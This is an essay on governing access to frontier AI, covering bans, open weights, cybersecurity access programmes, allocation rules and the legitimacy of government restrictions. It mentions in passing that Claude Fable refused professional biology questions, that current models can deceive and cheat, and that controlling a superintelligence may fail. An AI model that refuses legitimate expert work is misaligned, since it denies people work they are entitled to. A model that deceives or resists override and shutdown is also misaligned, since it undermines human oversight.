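If nobody can control a superintelligence, it makes little sense to argue about who should have access to one. *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create* defends this view, arguing that meaningful control would require people to understand the system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. It also argues that people would be in conflict with a faster, more strategic system and would lose whatever limits they had set at the start. That conflict seems likely if the AI has aims of its own. This part of the argument would be much weaker if developers could build a superintelligence that reliably accepted correction, but nobody knows yet whether they can.

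Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states would then build the technology first, that it will bring great benefits and that developers can make it safe. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they couldn't. He and the prohibitionists therefore disagree partly about whether developers can make the technology safe, which nobody has established.

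In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues for more time to study the dangers of AI. He says slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about those dangers. But today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computer networks, so he thinks researchers could learn a great deal by studying them for an extra year or two.

A long ban would be hard to enforce because training algorithms would keep getting more efficient. Even if efficiency grew by only 30% a year, training the same model would take about 190 times less computation after 20 years. A government could also restrict research on better algorithms, but it would then have to control ideas as well as hardware. Brakel's proposal to invest more in hardware that can verify compliance would help at first, while dangerous training runs still need many chips.

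### Everyone

Under open access, even the most capable models would be open-weight. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued for open models in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024). He thought that if everyone had similar models, governments and large companies could use their greater computing power to hold off smaller groups with bad intentions.

China's government also favours open models. At the Security Council, its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, urged countries to promote them and warned of major powers seeking "digital hegemony", AsiaOne reported. Chinese laboratories would gain from this because they make several of the best open-weight models, but after June 2026 it is reasonable to worry about depending on another country's companies.

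Chan and colleagues are more cautious, but they too think the spread of AI capabilities could help preserve checks on power. They suggest giving citizens and civil society timely access to AI that can help them detect, document and contest unlawful uses of AI.

Giving everyone the same weights would not make everyone equally powerful. A company with 100,000 chips can run a thousand times as many copies of a model as a university with 100, and it may also have a newer, unpublished model. Zuckerberg accepts this inequality and relies on the strongest users behaving well. His argument also works better for cyberattacks than for biological attacks, where one attacker could start an epidemic that thousands of well-equipped defenders could not quickly stop.

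Publishing weights is irreversible, but supporters of publishing can answer that keeping them closed may be irreversible too, because a small group with sole control of superintelligence might never give it up. A developer could partly address this concern by selling access to nearly everyone and watching for misuse, but the public would then depend on that developer and its government to keep the service running.

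### One project or several?

Competing projects may take more risks to get ahead. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, a team's position depends on its skill minus the precautions it takes, and the team that comes first gets everything, unless its AI causes a disaster. Adding teams can make a disaster more likely. Giving the teams more information about each other can too, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to drop some precautions.

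Merging American AI companies into a single project would end the race between them but not the race with China, which might speed up if the Chinese government saw the merger as preparation for a conflict.

A single project may also be easier to protect from spies. Suppose each of five laboratories has an independent 20% chance of having its model weights stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is then 67%. A single project would be a more tempting target, but even if that doubled its risk to 40%, a theft would still be less likely than with five laboratories. However, the thief would certainly get the country's best model. A single project would also have no rival using different safety methods, so one mistaken method could affect every advanced model in the country.

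Several projects protect better against the abuse of power than a single one. An engineer who refuses to do something can go to a competitor, and outsiders can compare one company's AI with another's. In a state project, the people who build the AI, those who decide on its use and those who classify the evidence would all answer to the same government. But having several companies does not fully protect against the state, as the events of June 2026 showed.

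The split into several projects may also be temporary. If fast recursive self-improvement widens the leader's advantage enough, one project could come to dominate the country's AI development without anyone having chosen that. While the leading companies remain closely matched, several projects under common safety rules seem better than one. The case for merging them would be much stronger if foreign spies were stealing model weights as often as the witnesses in Harris and Harris say.

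### Disagreements about facts and about values

Much of this debate depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. If research becomes only twice as fast, courts and legislatures may be able to keep up. If it becomes ten times as fast, a two-month court case would span 20 months of progress at the old pace, and a regulator that had to win in court before blocking a model would usually be too late. The measurements from 2026 do not rule out either possibility.

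The size of the leader's advantage also matters. Wide distribution and competition could limit what any one developer can do if open-weight models stay only a few months behind the best closed ones, but they will limit it much less if the gap grows. People also disagree about whether researchers can learn to control superintelligence, and whether inspectors could catch a country that broke an agreement. Tests and trial inspections could settle some of these disagreements before governments have to choose.

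Better evidence would not settle how much risk to accept. About 62 million people die each year, out of a little over eight billion. A very generous assumption is that superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths. Even then, a year's delay would save lives on average among people alive now if it cut the chance of everyone dying by more than about three quarters of a percentage point. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept the delay for a much smaller reduction in risk, while someone with an incurable disease might reasonably want to go faster. Amodei writes that his father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

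People also disagree about whom superintelligence should serve. Harris and Harris want it to serve the American people and give the United States a lasting advantage. The leaders who signed the September call want stronger oversight that doesn't widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. An American official and a Kenyan official could disagree about this even if they agreed on how fast recursive self-improvement would proceed.

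## How should limited access be shared out?

Governments and companies that limit access to powerful AI ration permission to use a model because some uses are dangerous, and computation because there are not enough chips for everybody. A fair rule for sharing computation may be terrible for deciding who gets permission. Hospitals could reasonably draw lots for spare computing time, but permission to use a model that can break into hospital networks should not be given by lottery. It probably makes most sense to vet users first, then guarantee each approved user some computation and divide the rest according to expected benefit.

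Companies already decide separately how much someone can use a model and what they can use it for. When Anthropic offered scientists free usage credits worth up to $50,000 per project, any researcher could apply. But Claude Fable blocked professional questions about biology and drug development, so even a biologist with credits had to use a weaker model for that work.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI choose their users

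Anthropic itself chose the first outside users of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners besides the company, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised these organisations computation as well as permission to use the model, with up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million per organisation if shared equally.

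In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any of these partners' software could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

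This is a greatest-benefit rule, with benefit measured by the damage that access might prevent. It favours widely used software over an unusual system that controls one town's water. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the best tools, and the rule left out nearly all of them. Even if only 200,000 need the tools, the roughly 200 members of Project Glasswing were one in a thousand of those.

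Since October, security workers have been able to apply for Mythos through a larger scheme, announced in Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules for its three levels. An independent researcher with a paid account and a photo ID can apply for the lowest level, Defense Access, and should hear back in two days. Red Team Access is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks to test defences. They must document their work, and each can give access to at most 75 people. Specialized Access, for testing systems such as power grids and payments between banks, is limited to 25 people per organisation. The US government helps review every application at this level, much as it would help choose the trusted partners under June's executive order.

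OpenAI also grants access by level of trust. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how the company split its Daybreak programme into two levels in August. The lower level, Daybreak Blue, removes the filters around the company's general model for defensive work. Daybreak Red provides models trained specifically for cybersecurity, which refuse far fewer requests. When OpenAI tested requests for advanced attack techniques, such as getting round a login, the general model completed 1.5% with its filters on and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue, while the specialised model completed 95%. Approved Daybreak Blue users therefore get almost none of the most dangerous help. In November the company added a newer model, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as trained to stay within the limits that researchers set.

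These choices also affect which companies succeed. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that access to models has become a competitive advantage in cybersecurity, alongside talent, data and infrastructure. The security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners in Project Glasswing, so their excluded rivals had to compete without Mythos. OpenAI has a similar programme for biology, which its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* limits to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. Even a good, safe laboratory does not qualify without such an agreement.

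### A head start for defenders

*Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, makes the general case for such programmes. It proposes "differential access", meaning that developers share a model's hacking abilities in a way that helps defenders more than attackers. Developers would promote wide use of low-risk abilities and give certain defenders priority access to medium-risk ones. They would withhold the most dangerous abilities by default, but still let some defenders use them to prepare for attackers who may soon have similar abilities.

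A head start helps more when defenders can make repairs quickly. Suppose a software company finds 600 flaws with a new model and can check and repair 30 a week. If attackers get a comparable open-weight model after four months (about 17 weeks), the company will have repaired 510 flaws and have 90 left. More computation for finding flaws would only add to the ones waiting for repair. Something similar seems to have happened in Project Glasswing. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said that checking, disclosing and repairing them had become the bottleneck. Many partners were also using Mythos to write repairs, but someone still has to test and install each one.

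Many of the organisations that most need help have the fewest people to do this. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* notes that federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure appeared less involved in the companies' programmes than technology firms were. It adds that developers design these programmes without a full view of the threats, some of which only intelligence agencies can see. An article by the 2025 report's team on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete plan for using access to improve defence where it was most needed. Jaya Baloo, an executive at the security company Aisle, warns in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* that limiting access can widen the gap between well-resourced organisations and everyone else.

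Organisations outside the programmes get some protection. If Microsoft repairs Windows, a small clinic benefits even without access to Mythos. But Microsoft will not fix the clinic's ten-year-old server or the booking system a local programmer wrote for it.

Both companies have since offered to subsidise access. OpenAI committed $1 billion over six months to Daybreak access for users such as local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks and nonprofits. Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). These subsidies pay for computation, but a rural water company with no security staff can do very little with them.

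Such a company would benefit more from having someone do the work for it. Anthropic lets approved security firms apply to run a "managed service", in which their staff use Claude on a customer's behalf and hand over only the finished work. A few hundred vetted firms could protect many thousands of customers, who wouldn't need permission to use the model themselves. This looks like the best answer to the objection that differential access leaves small organisations unprotected, provided somebody pays the firms to take on customers who can't afford them.

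### Rules from medicine

Doctors have long had to decide who gets an organ or a scarce vaccine. In *Principles for Allocation of Scarce Medical Interventions* (2009), the bioethicists Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel sorted eight simple rules into four groups. A lottery and first-come, first-served are meant to treat people equally. Treating the sickest or the youngest first favours the worst off. Saving the most lives, or the most years of life, aims for the greatest total benefit. The last group favours people who are useful to others, such as nurses in an epidemic, or who have been useful in the past.

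They concluded that no single rule was enough. They recommended a combination that gives priority to younger people, because they have had less of a life so far, and also considers how many people a treatment would save and for how long. Lotteries would settle close cases, and a person's usefulness to others would count mainly in public health emergencies. They rejected first-come, first-served because it favours people who are well informed and well connected. The same objection applies to an AI company that reviews applications in the order they arrive. A large bank has staff who can apply on the first day, while a charity may not hear of the programme for months.

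Parts of the comparison with medicine apply well to AI, especially the argument for combining rules. But a kidney can't hurt anybody except the patient who receives it, so doctors don't have to ask whether the patient will misuse it. The medical rules can therefore help in sharing out computation, but they offer almost no guidance on who should be permitted to use the AI.

The medical rules also assume that most of the benefit goes to the patient. When a power company repairs its control software, nearly all of the benefit goes to its customers, so rules for AI access have to treat usefulness to others as a main consideration instead of an exception for emergencies. It is also harder to say which organisation is worst off than which patient is, because a health ministry might be the poorest claimant, a small firm the easiest to break into, and a power grid the one under attack.

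Unlike a donor kidney, a data centre's computing time can be divided between claimants, and the split can be changed an hour later. The supply can also grow quickly. Mythos Preview cost Project Glasswing members $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once their credits ran out. Seven months later, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* listed prices of $8 and $40 for a better model, so the same money bought about three times as many tokens. A severe shortage of computation may therefore last only months, but a dangerous ability stays dangerous until people have prepared for it.

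### Price, equal shares and security clearance

Selling to the highest bidder is the simplest way to divide computation, and the money can pay for more chips. But a bid depends on wealth as well as need. An advertising company may bid more for a thousand hours of AI labour than a hospital in Malawi, even if the hospital would use it to save lives. Bidding is a very bad way to decide who is permitted to use the AI, because a gang that extorts money from hospitals can outbid a school.

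At the other extreme, everyone could get the same amount. In 2024 Sam Altman suggested, with few details, "universal basic compute" as a possible alternative to a universal basic income. Everyone would get a share of a future model's computing power, which they could use, sell or "donate it to somebody to use for cancer research", as TechSpot quoted him.

If the ten trillion tokens a day that Chan and colleagues give for OpenAI were split equally among eight billion people, each person would get 1,250, or less than a thousand words. If an AI researcher uses half a million tokens in a working day, one person would have to save their share for 400 days to run one for a single day. But if a million people donated their shares to a cancer institute, it could run the equivalent of 2,500 researchers every day.

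Most people would probably sell their shares, and the computation would then go to the same companies that would have bought it at auction. Universal basic compute would have a much larger effect on who gets paid than on who uses the AI. The writer Nicolle Weeks quotes Altman as since speaking more broadly of "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else". She objects that real redistribution requires public legislation and progressive taxes. Her objection is strong, because a company that hands out shares voluntarily can also stop doing so.

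Permission can't be tradable. If an approved hospital could sell its access to Mythos, the buyer might be someone the vetting was meant to exclude.

Security clearance is a much better basis for permission than nationality, because it is at least evidence of whether a person can be trusted. An article in the defence magazine War on the Rocks proposes giving full-strength hacking tools to federal agencies, infrastructure operators and contractors with clearances. Their use would be logged, and others could get access quickly in a major emergency. June's export directive, which went by nationality, shut out British government testers but would have let in any American criminal with an account. Neither clearance nor nationality is a good guide to how much computation someone should get.

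### An invented example

In this example, which uses made-up numbers, a developer has 1,000 units of computation to share among five claimants, who together want 1,800. "Benefit" is the harm that each unit would prevent, measured on a common scale.

| Claimant | Units wanted | Highest bid per unit | Benefit per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital group | 300 | $40 | 6 |
| Power grid operator | 300 | $60 | 9 |
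| Intelligence agency | 500 | $100 | 4 |
| Small firms | 400 | $30 | 5 |
| Poorer country's health ministry | 300 | $10 | 8 |

The worst-off rule in the next table ranks claimants by how little they can spend on their own defence, starting with the health ministry, then the small firms and the hospital group.

| Claimant | Price | Equal shares | Greatest benefit | Worst off first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
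| Hospital group | 200 | 200 | 300 | 300 |
| Power grid operator | 300 | 200 | 300 | 0 |
| Intelligence agency | 500 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Small firms | 0 | 200 | 100 | 400 |
| Health ministry | 0 | 200 | 300 | 300 |
| **Total benefit** | **5,900** | **6,400** | **7,400** | **6,200** |

An auction gives the health ministry nothing, although only the grid operator would do more good with each unit. Putting the worst off first gives the grid operator nothing, and a blackout would hurt the other four claimants too. Equal shares could fail badly if a partial allocation isn't enough to finish a task. If the grid operator needs all 300 units to check its control software, an equal share of 200 might leave the worst flaw unfound. A lottery that grants winners their full requests would then be better, because at least some claimants could finish their work.

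The greatest-benefit rule produces the most total benefit in this example because the example treats the benefits as known. In practice, someone has to estimate them, and every claimant has a reason to exaggerate. The intelligence agency can do so most easily because its evidence is secret. If it persuaded officials that its benefit was 10 per unit instead of 4, its share would rise from 0 to 500 units and the hospital group's would fall from 300 to 0.

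A guaranteed minimum limits this problem and reduces total benefit only slightly. Suppose every claimant gets 100 units and the other 500 go where they do the most good. The grid operator and the health ministry then get 300 each, the hospital group 200, and the agency and small firms 100 each. Total benefit is 7,200, less than 3% below the maximum. If officials believed the agency's inflated claim, the hospital group would still get its guaranteed 100 units.

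Access might also require a security clearance because the model is dangerous. If only the agency and the grid operator have cleared staff, they take the 800 units they want, and the other 200 sit idle while three claimants go without. The developer could use the spare units to offer those three a safer version of the model, or let cleared staff scan the hospitals' software for them. If access depended on nationality instead, only the health ministry would be shut out. That problem is part of the wider question of how countries share the benefits of AI.

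The example leaves out the developer, which may well be the largest user of its own chips. If it had 5,000 units and kept 4,000 for research, the five claimants would be competing for the remaining 1,000. Keeping so much could benefit everyone if the research doubled algorithmic efficiency, because those 1,000 units might then do the work of 2,000. But outsiders would benefit only if the developer let them use the improved model. To share out access fairly, a government therefore has to decide how much computation the developer may keep for self-improvement, as well as how customers divide the rest.

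### The two signals of GPS

The United States has run a two-tier system for a powerful technology before. GPS satellites broadcast time signals, which receivers use to work out their position. Until 2000 the government added errors to the civilian signal, so a position could be wrong by about 100 metres. The armed forces used an encrypted signal without the added errors. The government wanted to let ships and hikers navigate without giving enemies an accurate way to aim missiles.

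Civilians got much more from this arrangement than they would have from a ban, because accuracy to within 100 metres is enough to cross an ocean. It is not enough to direct a driver to the right street, so the government was also blocking harmless uses. AI companies can be more selective about what they block. In Anthropic's comparison, the public model, Fable 5.2, scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks, and the restricted version, Mythos 5.2, scored 75.3%. The safeguards made almost no difference to ordinary users on those tasks, although a biologist whose work they block would lose far more than that average suggests.

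Engineers soon found a way round the degraded GPS signal. A receiver whose exact location is known can measure the error and broadcast a correction to others nearby. The US Coast Guard set up a network of such stations for ships, which removed errors that another part of the government was adding. During the Gulf War of 1990–91, the armed forces were so short of military receivers that they bought civilian ones, and the government temporarily stopped degrading the signal. A restriction on AI could cause similar trouble if soldiers or hospital staff came to depend on the public version.

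GPS is a useful precedent for ending a restriction, but not for dividing computation, because adding a receiver doesn't reduce the signal available to others. In 1996 President Clinton announced that the government intended to stop degrading the signal within ten years, and that from 2000 the president would decide each year whether to continue. He ended the degradation in May 2000, and civilian positions became up to ten times more accurate overnight. AI would need a much shorter timetable. If open-weight models catch up in four months to a year, officials should review each restriction every few months and lift it once attackers can get the same abilities elsewhere.

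## What would make government control of access legitimate?

Government control of access is legitimate if the government has the right to decide who may use a model, even when it decides badly. Suppose an engineer at another company had thought Claude Fable 5 was dangerous and hacked into Anthropic's servers to switch it off. Even if the engineer had been correct about the danger, they would have had no right to make that decision. But a judge who convicts an innocent person after a fair trial has the right to decide the case, even though the verdict is wrong.

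This difference matters most when people disagree about the facts, as Anthropic and the US government did in June 2026. People who think a restriction is a mistake need another reason to accept it, and a law with clear standards and a quick appeal would give them one. The June directive gave them very little reason to. Even a good American law would do little for people in other countries.

### What gives anyone the right to decide?

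Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is normally justified when following it helps people act on reasons they already have. A hospital already has good reason to protect its patients' records, but it cannot test whether hackers could misuse a new model. If a government agency can, the hospital will probably protect its patients better by following the agency's decision than by guessing. In Raz's account, an agency can have authority over someone on one subject but not another. An agency that sees intelligence reports might have authority over Anthropic on whether foreign spies are using a model, but not on how hard a filter is to bypass, which Anthropic may understand better.

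In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls started from the fact that citizens disagree deeply about religion and morality. He held that political power is fully proper only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens could reasonably be expected to endorse. On the most basic questions, officials should therefore argue from common sense and uncontroversial science. This makes it harder to justify restricting AI because of recursive self-improvement. An official who said that an intelligence explosion was coming next year would be relying on a forecast that many reasonable people reject. A better argument is that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies a precaution that imposes little burden, since people with very different forecasts can accept that.

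Philip Pettit puts more weight on whether people can contest power. He argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still not free, because the master could turn cruel whenever he liked. A company that can sell its product only while officials approve of it is in a similar but much milder position, even if the officials never withdraw their approval. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit adds that people who lose a political decision should be able to put it down to tough luck rather than ill will. Anthropic's supporters found it hard to see the directive that way in June. The government had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and EFF, a digital rights group, wrote that the government had "repeatedly singled out one AI company". Nobody has shown that the directive was retaliation, but people could not rule that out without published evidence.

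*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, 2006) sets standards for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which answer to no world electorate. Such a body needs the continuing consent of democratic governments. It must also respect basic human rights, do better than the feasible alternatives and follow its own rules. Outsiders have to be able to check all this, so the body must give them reliable information and let them dispute its terms. An international AI agency could meet these standards without being fully democratic.

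The philosopher Seth Lazar asks similar questions about companies that exercise power through AI. His *Automatic Authorities* (2024) connects the advance of AI with the rise of extremely powerful corporations and a weakened state. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Algorithms and the justification of power*, he thinks the powerful must both pursue the right purpose and use their power in the right way. He adds that ordinary members of the community must be able to find out whether those who govern them do so legitimately.

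In *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, Jørgensen (2023) highlights Lazar's point that people who design and manage algorithmic systems are already governing. Anthropic governs in this sense when it decides which biology questions Fable 5 will refuse or which organisations get Mythos 5. A badly run government restriction therefore doesn't show that Anthropic has the right to decide instead.

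### Five tests for a restriction

Five days after the directive, Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed that the United States could now stop a frontier model from spreading but had no clear answer on who should make that decision, what evidence should trigger it, or how the public would know it was justified.

The philosophers' accounts suggest five practical tests. A restriction should rest on a power that a legislature gave officials in advance. Officials should give public reasons for using that power. Someone independent should be able to challenge their evidence. A court or similar body should be able to reverse the decision on appeal, in time for the reversal to matter. The people affected should have a say, at least when the government writes the rules.

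How much each test matters depends on the account of legitimacy. Someone who agrees with Raz might accept a secretive agency with an excellent record, since people would do better by following it. Pettit would object that nobody could stop the agency if it began to misuse its power.

| Test | June 2026 directive | Voluntary review framework | Licensing statute | State-run project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
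| Basis in law | Disputed use of export law | Executive order, with no power to compel | Yes | Yes, if Congress knows what it is funding |
| Public reasons | "National security", without details | Text unpublished | Could require them | Mostly secret |
| Evidence open to challenge | Not before the shutdown | Hacking tests classified | Could require independent tests | Only inside the government |
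| Appeal | Courts, but too slowly | None known, though companies may decline | Could guarantee a quick one | Almost none for outsiders |
| A say for those affected | None | Leading companies commented on a draft | Through Congress and public consultation | Through elections, if voters know enough |

The directive does worst. The letter contained no evidence, and the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, which would have left no time to contest any. Congress has also exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the usual law on challenging federal agencies. A company can still argue in court that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but it is much harder to argue that their decision was unreasonable. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found it troubling for the rule of law that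 the public knew so few of the facts.

The voluntary framework does somewhat better because a company can refuse, at least on paper. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warns that the classified threshold gives the government some freedom to widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public.

The licensing statute looks good in the table partly because its terms have not been written yet. If Congress let the commerce secretary ban any model at will, a ban would have a firm basis in law, but the company might not be given reasons, shown the evidence or allowed to appeal.

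A state-run project could have even less outside scrutiny, and voters can hardly judge a project that is kept secret from most of the people they elect. Congress paid for the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, but very few members knew what the money was for. When Senator Harry Truman's committee began asking about one of the project's sites in 1943, the secretary of war persuaded him to stop. Truman got a full briefing on the bomb only in April 1945, almost two weeks after he became president.

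### Anthropic's own standard

On the day of the directive, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said the directive did not meet this standard, as Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) reported.

This standard covers the legal basis, public reasons and, at least roughly, the evidence. A "fair" process might include an appeal, but Anthropic's sentence does not mention one, or a say for anyone besides the developer. A process could completely satisfy a developer while excluding its customers and the public.

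Anthropic would also benefit from such a law. It would make another sudden shutdown less likely, and a company that already employs many safety testers can meet new requirements more easily than a young competitor. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, an essay that opposes licensing, suggests that Anthropic may see the directive as a partial win because it set a precedent for requiring a licence. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 43% of Americans surveyed thought AI companies' proposals for regulation were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

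The company's interest is a reason to look closely at the details, such as who pays the evaluators and which competitors the law would cover, but it does not make the company's standard wrong. The Cato Institute and Lawfare also wanted Congress to establish a proper process.

### When the evidence has to stay secret

Officials sometimes have good reasons for secrecy. For example, publishing a way around Fable 5's safeguards would have helped attackers. But officials don't have to keep the rules of a review secret, and they have much less reason to hide evidence about a bypass once the developer has blocked it. A law could require publication of that evidence after 90 days unless a judge agreed to a delay.

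Judges with access to secrets could examine the evidence in the meantime. The United States has had such a court since 1978. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court considers requests to spy on suspected foreign agents. It normally hears only the government's side, and between 1979 and 2012 it rejected about a dozen of nearly 34,000 applications. That figure is a little misleading, because the government often changed its requests after the court raised objections. But the court also secretly approved the collection of millions of Americans' phone records, which the public learned about from Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. Two years later Congress told the court to appoint outside experts who can argue for privacy and civil liberties in important cases.

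An AI developer would be better placed than a surveillance target, because it would know about the case and its cleared staff could run the disputed model to check the government's claims. Its customers and everyone else would have to rely on the judges' word. That falls short of Lazar's condition that ordinary people can find out whether those in power are acting legitimately.

### When there is no time for a vote

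Congress can take years to pass a law, but attackers might exploit a dangerous model within hours. Legislators would probably do best to agree on emergency powers in advance and make them expire. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) that a president facing a terrorist attack could act alone only until the legislature had time to consider the matter. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. Further two-month extensions would need majorities of 60%, then 70%, then 80%.

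An order restricting access to an AI model might lapse after seven days unless a judge found enough evidence for it, and after 60 days unless Congress extended it. Officials could still have suspended Fable 5 on the evening of 12 June, but by 19 June they would have had to show a judge how it helped attackers in ways that other public models did not. Anthropic's tests of those other models might then have influenced the judge's decision while Fable 5 was still offline.

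Expiry dates are a weak protection if governments keep renewing their powers. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and American presidents have renewed it for more than 45 years. An expiry date also does not cancel the promises a company made to get its product back. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, but Anthropic's commitments on future models outlasted them. A law could make such commitments expire too, or require a judge to approve them.

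Rules agreed in advance can also miss a new danger, just as the June order's hacking tests could miss a model that is dangerous mainly because it can do AI research.

### People who are affected but cannot vote

An American election gives a nurse in Kenya no say over a model that her hospital uses. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that models like Mythos can help cyber defenders worldwide, and that regulators need information about what these models can do. Rawls wrote about citizens of a single state, so his principle is little help in the nurse's case. Buchanan and Keohane's standards fit her case better, but they wrote them for international institutions, not for one government whose decisions affect people everywhere.

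Giving foreigners notice, reasons and a hearing is more practical than giving a vote to everyone affected, which would include most of the world. There is a precedent for requiring such procedures. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges considered an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles well enough while fishing. They accepted the ban's aim but objected to how officials applied it, partly because exporting countries got no hearing, written reasons or appeal. The United States changed its procedures and was able to keep the ban.

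A hearing gives foreigners much less power than a vote would, because the officials who hold it answer to American voters, who may not mind if foreigners lack access. Trade law also has a national security exception, which the United States would almost certainly invoke for a frontier model. Agreements made in advance could guarantee access for an ally's safety testers, but they would not help people in countries without such agreements.

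### When the company knows more than the regulator

An agency that cannot test a model properly has to rely on the company it is supposed to check. The voluntary framework also depends on that company's goodwill. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes an anonymous legal expert who asked why a developer would cooperate if it thought inaccurate government tests could lead to such drastic action.

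Aviation shows how this dependence can go wrong. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and its officials did not fully understand a new flight-control system. One of the planes crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total.

On Raz's account, the agency could have authority over whether to release a model even if it is somewhat less expert than the company. The company may understand its model better and still judge the risk worse, because it loses money if the model stays off the market. But the agency needs enough skill to notice when the company is wrong.

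The government could hire its own testers, pay them well and give them a legal right to examine models, including those that companies use only internally. Companies would probably still outbid it for the best people, and a tester's knowledge could be out of date within a year. The staff and computing power that Anthropic offered after the directive would help, but accepting them would also give the company influence over its examiners. Other AI companies can supply expertise too, as Amazon did when it reported the bypass, although a direct rival would have a reason to exaggerate its findings.

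### Whom the public wants in control

Polls give some idea of what the people affected want, but public support does not make a decision legitimate, because a majority can support something unfair. Verasight carried out its survey a week after the directive. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey that finished the day before the directive. Anthropic (2026) published a much larger survey, which it paid the polling company YouGov to run. Fox News asked voters to choose between parts of the government and the industry.

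| Poll | People asked | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 1,690 US adults, June 2026 | Who should "generally have the final say" in AI safety disputes | Government 49%, AI companies 15%, not sure 35% |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely US voters, June 2026 | Required or voluntary government review of the most capable models | Required 65%, voluntary 22% |
| Anthropic | 51,993 Americans aged 16 or over, November–December 2025 | Whom they trust to make decisions about how AI is developed and used | Independent experts 43%, federal government 20%, international bodies 20%, AI companies 15% |
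| Fox News | US voters, December 2025 | Who should oversee AI | Tech industry 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24%, president 11% |

The industry came first in the Fox News poll only because the pollsters split the government into three answer choices. The states, Congress and the president together got 61%. Few voters chose the president, although his administration issued the June directive.

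Verasight's wording, if anything, favoured the companies. Only the pro-company answer included a reason, "since they understand the technology better than regulators". In another question, 81% supported letting the federal government block a model "if it is found to pose a risk". But respondents could not answer "not sure", and the question covered only cases where a risk had already been established, which was the main point in dispute in June. When Verasight asked whom people trusted more to judge whether Anthropic's model was safe, 56% said they did not know enough about the case.

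Many people seem to want the government to have this power without trusting the people who would use it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in an October poll considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In the same poll, 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

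The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, asked American adults who should determine the development of superhuman AI. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations were the top three choices, and AI companies came fourth. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) report asking 2,000 US adults in spring 2025 whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Of those who chose an institution, more than half preferred a partnership, either between several countries or between government and business. Yet 72% of all respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at least six out of ten, so many people apparently want their country to lead without wanting its government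 to have sole control.

These preferences may not put much pressure on Congress. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. Both Democrats and Republicans wanted the public rather than Silicon Valley billionaires to decide the future of AI, but the voters ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about.

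## Could control of access let a few people take power?

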